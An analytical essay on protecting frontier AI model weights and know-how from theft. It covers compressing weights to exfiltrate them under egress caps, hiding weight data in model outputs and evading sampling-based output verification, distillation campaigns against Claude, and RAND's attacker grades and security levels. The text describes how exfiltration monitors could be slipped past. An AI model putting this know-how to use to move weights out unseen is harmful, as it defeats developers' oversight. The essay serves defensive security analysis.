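There is little evidence for the higher compression figures. In the best result, Brown and colleagues reduced a small model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they reduced a model with 7 billion parameters to 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, on a test where guessing gets about 25%, although they did much less to repair it.

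The researchers didn't test any larger model in full. They measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals for a model with 70 billion parameters. The match was very good even at a 160th of the original size, which suggests that large models may be easier to compress, but they didn't check whether the compressed model still worked. Their theft scenario involves a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as large as the biggest one they fully tested. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor guide to whether a compressed model could still do a day's programming.

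Some of the scenario's assumptions favour the thief, who has already broken into the server and can read the weights unencrypted, with no protection built into the chips. The chance of detection is 0.1% a day regardless of how much the thief does, and the calculation ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's machines, which the developer might notice. Other assumptions favour the defender, in particular that the thief has no physical access and can't carry the file out on a drive.

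A developer can't do much to make its weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, and it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A developer setting an egress limit would be unwise to count on a theft taking 18.5 days, but there is no good evidence that a thief could get a working frontier model out in 4.4 hours under the same cap.

### Checking what leaves with the answers

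A developer has to let answers reach customers, so someone who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, but the random choices depend on a number called the seed. With the same weights, question and seed, the model should produce almost the same answer again. The developer can therefore record the seeds and have a separate, trusted computer check a random sample of answers. If a token differs from what the model would have chosen, someone may have altered it to carry hidden data.

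The match isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens uncertain. A careful thief could still hide data in this normal variation, so the check limits the leak but doesn't stop it. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden information. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

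That figure holds only if the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could shrink them 16 times without ruining them, 200 days would fall to 12.5, or to two with hundredfold compression. On the other hand, 0.5% is an upper bound, and Rinberg and colleagues expect a real thief to manage much less. But they tested only open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 ordinary prompts, and a thief might find unusual prompts that leave more tokens uncertain.

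The method works only if the thief can't tamper with the checking computer or the logs, and can't predict which answers it will check. It also assumes that the weights can leave only through the model's answers, so it doesn't cover someone who removes a disk. False alarms could also be a problem, and the paper is inconsistent about their rate, which is below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. Over a billion checked tokens, the first rate would mean fewer than 10 million false alarms and the second would mean 100,000.

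In October 2026 Anthropic, where one of the paper's co-authors works, reported a working version of the idea, a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. This shows that the system can run on real traffic, but it is less clear whether it would catch a capable thief, because Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

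### Knowledge that can't be locked in a server

A developer that kept every copy of its weights safe could still lose much of what makes them valuable, because part of that value is knowledge of how to build such models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a method of improving a model after its main training, or a trick for running it faster. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

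A thief who gets the weights can also learn some of these insights from them. Someone who learns only the method still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model with it, but the method can improve every model they train afterwards, while a stolen weight file provides only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing that idea before its publication wouldn't have given anyone a model to run, but it would have helped them make each later model much more useful.

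Insights are harder to isolate than weights. They exist in many forms at once, such as code on a researcher's machine, design documents, chat messages, board slides and the memories of everyone who worked on the project. The developer can't confine them to a few servers, because researchers need to know them to do their jobs. It can revoke a departing employee's access, but that person still remembers how the training worked. Some insights are also visible from outside the company. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know that such a model is possible and can try to build their own.

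Size doesn't protect ideas either. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A 500-word explanation of an idea takes up about 3 kilobytes and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in a few thousandths of a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories that range from breaking into software to bribing staff and tampering with suppliers. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A thief may be able to steal an idea just by watching or listening, which would rarely be enough to steal a weight file.

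The five proposed insight security levels are meant to stop increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. They build on the security levels for weights and rely mainly on compartments, which limit the information available to any one person or system. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists, and level 4 separates them with encryption. At level 5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and live on site.

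These levels rest mostly on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted at a workshop in May 2025 and afterwards, and not on a record of actual thefts. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth the lost productivity. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted some physical measures that experts from intelligence work considered essential. Strict compartments do reduce productivity, because they are designed to stop researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how AI research progresses.

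A developer controls whom it tells about an insight, but it can only influence whether they pass it on. It has no control over whether a rival discovers the same technique independently, which would make the secret worth much less even if it never leaked.

### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities from the outputs the developer sells. This is called distillation, and it involves training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers often distill their own models, mainly to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security problem when a company does it to someone else's model without permission.

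Distillation doesn't require stealing a file, and neither of the defences above helps much against it. An egress limit has to let answers through to customers, and the distiller poses as a customer. Output verification wouldn't detect it, because each answer does come from the model.

Governments began to treat the practice as a security threat in 2026. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign firms of copying US models in this way. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said copying let these firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

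The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and saves them a great deal of time and money.

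The advisory doesn't show how the agencies reached these conclusions, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It places DeepSeek's distillation for two of its models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of US models involved includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, has more detailed figures. The company attributes campaigns against its models to seven Chinese firms, five of which also appear in the agencies' advisory. It gives totals for five of the seven, and the daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

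| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

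The first two averages assume that the campaigns ran for the full three months. The periods differ so much that the totals alone are misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

These are counts of exchanges, not measures of how much the student models learned. Some of the traffic had another purpose. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly passing some of its customers' questions to Claude, showing them Claude's answers, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions. Still, the agencies' separate accusations against five of the same firms make Anthropic's basic account more likely to be right.

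Distillation doesn't reproduce the weights. The student model has its own weights and may have a different size and design. Brown and colleagues note that earlier researchers recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface, but that layer is a small part of the whole. In the academic experiments that Brown and colleagues cite, students usually performed significantly worse than their teachers. Kratsios said that distilled models "appear" to match their teachers, but a student that does so on popular benchmarks may do worse on unfamiliar work.

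General reasoning ability seems to carry over to the student model, at least in part. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. A model trained on Claude's answers may learn to reason more like Claude without learning to refuse the same requests, and Anthropic's filters stay on Anthropic's servers.

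A developer has some control over this loss. It decides whether to sell access, which countries to serve and how much of a model's reasoning customers can see. Customers now see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. But the developer can't be sure who its customers are. Alibaba used two main groups of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first group, which numbered nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. SenseTime, one of the seven firms, bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers, so it could get the material without sending Claude the questions itself. Answers can be copied as easily as a weight file, and Anthropic could not control these copies once it had sent the answers to someone else.

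### How long control over the asset lasts

Control over the asset depends on which part of it is at stake, and each part has its own point of no return.

| Part of the asset | The developer's control beforehand | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Direct control over the number of copies, their location and who may read them | A usable copy leaves the developer's systems |
| Insights | Direct control over whom it tells, influence over whether they repeat it | An outsider learns the idea or discovers it independently |
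| Abilities visible in answers | Direct control over what it offers for sale, influence over who really buys it | The developer sends the answers |

Arnold claims that an organisation has a fair amount of control over its assets. This is most true of the weight files, but only while every copy stays inside the organisation, and the developer may not know when one has left. It is least true of the model's answers, because the developer gives up control of them many millions of times a day in the normal course of business.

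Keeping a model private protects it against distillation better than any filter. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the general public can use. But a developer that keeps a model private gives up revenue, and the weights still sit on servers that someone could break into.

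## Vulnerability: what a developer can close, and against which attackers

How easily someone could break into those servers depends on the weaknesses in them and in everything connected to them. Arnold counts such weaknesses under likelihood, but they take up most of a security team's time. The team can patch software, close unused accounts, reduce the number of people with access and check what the company buys from suppliers. It can't reduce the number of spies, or make the weights less valuable without making the model worse.

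A weakness is a vulnerability only in relation to a given attacker, so a server can be secure against one attacker and not another. A hobbyist may never find a flaw that an intelligence service with a hundred specialists would find within months. A developer therefore needs a way to grade attackers before it can describe its own weaknesses, and RAND published a widely used one in 2024.

### Five grades of attacker and 38 routes to the weights

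For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers defined five grades of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, which combine an attacker's money, skills, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it.

The grades describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in more than one. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it makes untargeted or low-priority attacks, and a leading intelligence agency moves from OC4 to OC5 when the operation is one of its top priorities. The grade a developer faces therefore depends partly on how high a priority its weights are for an attacker.

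The researchers then listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws that the victim hasn't repaired or doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in login and encryption systems |
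| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure spare copies |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Break-ins, planted devices, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

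The researchers listed an attack route if they found a real attack that had used it. They also included a few routes that several experts vouched for based on secret cases, or that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the listed routes, though mostly against targets other than AI developers.

Attackers can steal weights in many ways, so it is hard for a developer to protect them with one strong defense. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

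### How the experts scored each route

RAND estimated how feasible each route is for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could use the route successfully against an average technology company with only the most common protections. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them takes further steps. If a grade includes very different attackers, the score reflects the one best able to use the route.

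RAND's score covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks. Willingness is a characteristic of the attacker rather than the defence. A low score for bribery might mean that bribery rarely works or that few groups would risk it for the weights of an ordinary model. If the model became much more valuable, the score could rise even if the company had no new weakness. Gordon and Loeb treat vulnerability as separate from the chance of an attack, but RAND's scores partly combine the two.

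The experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts and discussed the scores at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, because some experts gave ranges or only verbal comments.

The estimates largely agreed on ordinary hacking and on the three lower grades of attacker (OC1 to OC3). They differed much more on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and the two highest grades (OC4 and OC5), so they are least certain for the attackers who are hardest to stop. Eight attack routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

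RAND warns that its scores may be too low. Most sophisticated attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on cost can also mislead, because an attacker can use the same flaw against many victims. If finding a serious flaw in a web browser costs $500,000, a state that uses it against ten victims pays $50,000 for each, and one that already has the flaw pays very little to attack the next victim.

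### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. The researchers used the feasibility scores to assign each measure that blocks a particular route to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. They then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backups in case one defence fails. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below.

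| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Guarded data centres, tracking of weight copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying difficult, decoy systems |
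| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection that companies would need government help to achieve |

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company, a secret software flaw or more time studying the system than its own engineers have had. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The developer can't rely on finding every flaw, so it tries to reduce the number of places where a flaw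 would matter.

For example, a developer might have 40 programs that can read the weights. It could search all 40 for flaws, or it could change its systems so that only three small programs have access. The other 37 may still have flaws, but those flaws would no longer give an attacker direct access to the weights.

Each RAND security level describes the protection needed to stop a given type of attacker if that attacker tried. A system at SL3 would probably stop a criminal syndicate, whether or not one ever attacks it. In the same way, engineers can rate a flood wall for a five-metre flood without knowing how often such floods occur. Converting a security level into a yearly chance of theft therefore requires a separate estimate of who will attack and how often.

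"Probably" also means that some attempts may succeed. If a system has a 90% chance of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. Defences that would be inadequate for a developer facing a serious attempt every month may be enough for one facing a single serious attempt in a decade.

The levels are also ambiguous because each has both a definition, which describes the result, and a list of measures, which is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to achieve it. RAND says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt every measure listed for SL3 and still be open to a criminal syndicate, for instance because it had set one up badly. Anyone who claims that a company has reached SL3 should say whether they mean the result or the list.

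### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic (2023) introduced its own tiers of protection in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since revised many times. Its most capable models fall under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two standards cover different attackers.

The company's February 2026 Risk Report explains ten security controls for these models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the August edition lists the same ten in Appendix 6.4 but redacts caveats on six without identifying which six.

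Several of the controls make it harder to obtain or use someone's access. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. Staff log in only from company-approved devices, using physical security keys that don't work on fake login pages. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations, even for someone with valid credentials.

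The company also allows only pre-approved programs on employees' computers and separates its more sensitive networks from the rest. It blocks anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside its own security boundary, and it limits how fast data can leave. A central monitoring system collects records from across the company and searches them for unusual activity.

Many of these measures limit what an attacker can do with a weakness without removing it. An employee may still give away a login, for example, but the thief has to use it from an approved device and network location, and may need a second employee's approval to access the weights. This is useful because a company with thousands of staff can't prevent every mistake. It also means counting the company's known weaknesses would be a poor way to measure its security.

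The ten controls don't match any one of RAND's levels. RAND lists physical security keys at SL2 and approval by several people at SL3. Limits on output first appear at SL4, where RAND calls for hardware enforcement, while Anthropic describes its own limits as network-level restrictions. None of the ten deals directly with break-ins at a data centre or flaws in chips, although Anthropic includes physical and supply-chain attacks in its threat analysis. The list covers only "notable" controls, and in 2024 the company also planned to search its premises for listening devices and to plant fake model weights as decoys.

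Anthropic directly controls all ten measures but can only influence how well they work. In its safety roadmap, it promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but does not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers adapt.

### Attackers outside the standard

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers without state backing, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes three kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which could build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about; and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by their access to systems that process the weights.

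Until May 2025, this last exclusion explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This made the standard easier to meet without changing what a dishonest employee could do.

Anthropic still has some defence against the excluded attackers. Requiring a second person's approval, for example, makes theft harder for skilled insiders as well as unskilled ones. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim its defences are good enough to stop them. This is more informative than a general promise of strong security, because outsiders learn which attackers could probably succeed. In August the company added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. It has better evidence for this claim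 about itself than about its competitors.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China.

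Anthropic disputed how the story described the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders can read a company's published policies and interview people who know it, but they can't check whether every server complies with the policies or whether the monitoring system detects a test attack. Reviewers without access may underrate a company's security because they miss good defences it keeps secret, or overrate it because they miss an old server that everyone has forgotten.

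The rating for Anthropic fits what the company has published. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders who have access to systems that process the weights. SL3 should therefore stop a resentful engineer who works on those systems, but ASL-3 doesn't cover that attacker. A company that did only what ASL-3 requires could easily fall just short of SL3.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. It consists of the two unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement, and Faisal notes that Reuters couldn't verify the story. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

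The story also raises the question of whether the companies can't do better or have chosen not to. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanks for contributing to its framework, thinks the companies' security spending doesn't match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do much more and that governments should require it. However, *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

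Both views can be right. A company that hasn't fully reached SL3 can still adopt many measures that require no new inventions or government help, such as banning personal devices near the machines that hold its weights. These measures would stop more attackers, even if the most capable states could still get in. Complete protection is impossible, but that is a poor reason to stop at SL3. Reaching SL5, however, would probably take more than extra spending.

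### Weaknesses in other companies' products

A developer can fix its own code and settings, but other companies supply much of the software and nearly all the hardware around the weights. The developer's control over a flaw in a supplier's product depends on how much the supplier knows about the flaw and how much it has done to address it.

If the supplier has issued a repair, the developer only has to install it. This can be difficult because a large company has many thousands of machines and some repairs interrupt work, so RAND expects faster updates at each of the first three levels. If the supplier knows about the flaw but hasn't finished a repair, the developer can only restrict or disconnect the product, like the furniture retailer with its faulty web interface. If only the attacker knows about the flaw, no defender can repair it. Security specialists call this a zero-day, because the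 supplier has had no days to respond. The developer can only arrange its systems so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to reach the weights, which is why RAND's SL3 requires two independent layers of security.

Two layers of security help most when their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each one. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through both is 1%. But if the layers are two products that depend on the same supplier's login software, a single flaw in that software could open both, and the chance could be close to 10%.

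Hardware flaws are harder to deal with. Chips and other components contain firmware, low-level software beneath the operating system, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can bypass defences higher up. The maker can sometimes fix firmware with an update, but a flaw in the design of the chip itself may remain until the chip is replaced. At SL4, RAND expects the developer to use only devices whose hardware has passed a source-code audit. A developer can demand this when it buys equipment, but the manufacturer owns the code and has to agree to let auditors see it.

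Developers can also choose suppliers more carefully and inspect what arrives. In 2024 Anthropic planned to scan all the outside software its programs depend on, to require records of where software packages came from, and to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers. These measures catch known problems and make tampering during delivery harder, but they do little about flaws the manufacturer hasn't noticed.

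Cloud services reduce some weaknesses and create others. RAND observes that an organisation gains many protections by using a modern cloud provider, because the provider guards the buildings and maintains the basic systems. A small developer would probably do this worse by itself. But a developer can't inspect or repair the provider's systems as freely as its own.

Using several cloud providers increases the number of places where the weights could be exposed. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. If, hypothetically, three providers each had an independent 2% chance a year of a breach that exposed the weights, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 5.9%. The developer could lower that chance by leaving one provider, but would lose computing capacity and customers. The August report also lists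 uneven security among new computing providers as a growing problem.

An incident in April 2026 shows how a supplier's access can become a weakness even when the weights stay safe. Contractors at firms that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. That model was reachable for about two weeks, and Anthropic didn't know about the problem for most of that time. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody gained access to the weights or to customer data.

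The table applies the three grades of control to these weaknesses.

| Weakness | Who can remove it | The developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code, settings and accounts | The developer | Direct, once it has found the weakness |
| A supplier's flaw with a repair available | The developer, by installing the repair | Direct |
| A supplier's flaw without a repair | The supplier | Influence, by restricting or disconnecting the product |
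| A flaw known only to the attacker | Nobody, until someone else finds it | Influence, by adding independent layers |
| A flaw in chips or firmware | The manufacturer | Influence, through purchasing and isolation |
| Poor security at a cloud provider | The provider | Influence, through contracts and the choice of provider |

A developer can reduce its exposure in every row by using fewer products or connecting them to fewer systems, so no row is wholly external. In most rows, though, it can't remove the weakness itself.

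### Keeping the weights inside protected hardware

One proposal would make many of these weaknesses less important by preventing even a server's operators from reading the weights on it. Encryption already protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to compute with decrypted weights to answer a question, and someone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy them. The compression scenario of Brown and colleagues assumes a thief with this control.

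Confidential computing is the more developed way to close this gap. The chip does its calculations in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. RAND lists it at SL4 but adds "when available", since a developer can use it only on chips that support it.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a tamper-proof secure weight module, specialised hardware that would protect weights against theft or misuse. It could take in questions and send out answers while the weights stayed inside. Banks already use similar devices for encryption keys. The device uses a key on request without revealing it, so an employee can approve a payment but can't steal the key.

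Weights are much harder to protect in this way than keys. A key is at most a few hundred bytes and needs little computation, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes and have to run at full speed across many of the fastest chips. The protected area would have to include those chips and the connections between them, or the weights would be exposed in transit. A finished model that only answers questions would probably be easier to enclose than one in training, because researchers need to examine and change a model while they train it.

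More than 20 experts contributed to the agenda, and 14 of them scored the proposals at a workshop. Their scores put confidential computing fourth in importance and the weight module eighth. Neither is among the ten most cost-effective proposals, a ranking that is also based on how difficult each proposal would be and how much work is already under way. The experts apparently thought that protected hardware would be valuable but difficult, or that others were already working on it.

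Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and three of them disclose that some recommendations could benefit it financially. Their examples include auditing, red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to test it), standards and public-private partnerships. The weight module isn't one of them, so there is less reason to suspect bias in this ranking than in some of the others.

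Protected hardware would change whom the developer has to trust. A flaw in the operating system or a dishonest administrator would be less dangerous, because neither would expose the weights directly. But the whole defence would depend on the protected chip, so a flaw there would be more dangerous, and only the chip's maker could repair it. RAND's list of attack routes includes breaking the physical security of hardware, so a protected chip might stop most thieves but not a state that could buy copies of the chip and study them in a laboratory. It would also not prevent distillation or the leak of insights.

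### What strict security costs in research speed

The simplest way to make a system less vulnerable is to let fewer people and machines connect to it. For a frontier developer, this conflicts with the system's purpose. Researchers need to run many experiments on large models, and customers expect finished models to be available over the internet at all times. RAND notes that this demand limits how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

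Small delays add up. If 500 researchers each lost half an hour a day to approvals and restricted tools, the company would lose 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time people. These numbers are hypothetical, and they leave out the larger loss from experiments that researchers never try because getting permission is too much trouble.

Some measures are much less disruptive than this. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers convenient tools that didn't need direct access to the weights. If such a tool does what a researcher needs, the company removes a route for theft and hardly slows anyone down. Security that depends on isolation can't avoid slowing people down, because it works by making the weights harder to reach.

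Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of its main research systems under "extreme security practices", including separation from outside networks, to test how expensive isolation would be. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could work on a long list of ordinary improvements. It argued that security depends on the weakest link and that those improvements would do more good in the near term. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

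By October Anthropic had built the prototype and considered the goal broadly achieved. It had spent most of the effort running real types of work in the isolated environment to measure lost productivity, and it hadn't added physical security to match. Its update gives no figure for the loss. The company now plans to put systems that answer users' questions into isolated environments "in the near future", and has started introducing some of the prototype's controls into its working systems. It aims to complete most of the ordinary improvements by July 2027.

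## The external threat: how a developer's choices affect who attacks

Whether those improvements are enough depends partly on who tries to steal the weights in the meantime. Arnold puts threats entirely outside an organisation's control, which is nearly true for the furniture retailer. But a frontier AI developer can affect the threats it faces, because it makes something attackers want and sells tools that some of them use.

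Dividing threat into capability, intent and opportunity makes Arnold's claim easier to test. All three vary with the kind of attacker.

| | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly tools that anyone can buy, steal or download | Strong AI engineers, usually few hackers | Large budgets, specialist staff and years of patience |
| Intent | Money from extortion or resale | Catching up with a competitor | Military, intelligence and economic advantage |
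| Opportunity | Whatever the internet exposes | Customer accounts, former employees | Suppliers, equipment in transit, recruited agents |

A developer has the most influence over opportunity. It chooses its suppliers, cloud providers and staff, each of which gives attackers a possible starting point. But some opportunities are outside its control. According to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), hackers aligned with China tried to steal AI policy experts' login details by posing as an Anthropic employee and a former White House employee. Anthropic can secure its own accounts, but it can't stop outsiders from impersonating its staff.

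### Capability and the release of Mythos

A state's hacking budget and skill don't depend on what one company does. However, hackers now use AI models, and AI developers decide which models to release, to whom and with what safeguards.

Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, working attacks that use a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. They were most worried that it could combine several partial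 exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, so the restriction could only give defenders more time. Anthropic later put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5. It has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but blocks more requests.

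How long the restriction delayed attackers depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If other developers had kept to the trend, their best model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. On this estimate, Anthropic could keep the ability from attackers for some months but not for years.

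The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked.

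In May, however, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early alarm looked excessive a month after the model's release. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did as well as Mythos. Epoch AI convincingly explains at least some of the disagreement: some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. A quiet first month is also weak evidence that the alarm was excessive, because Anthropic had given the model only to organisations it trusted.

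It is less clear how useful such a model would be for stealing weights. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, which is what a thief would face at a competent AI developer.

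### Free models and what attackers already do

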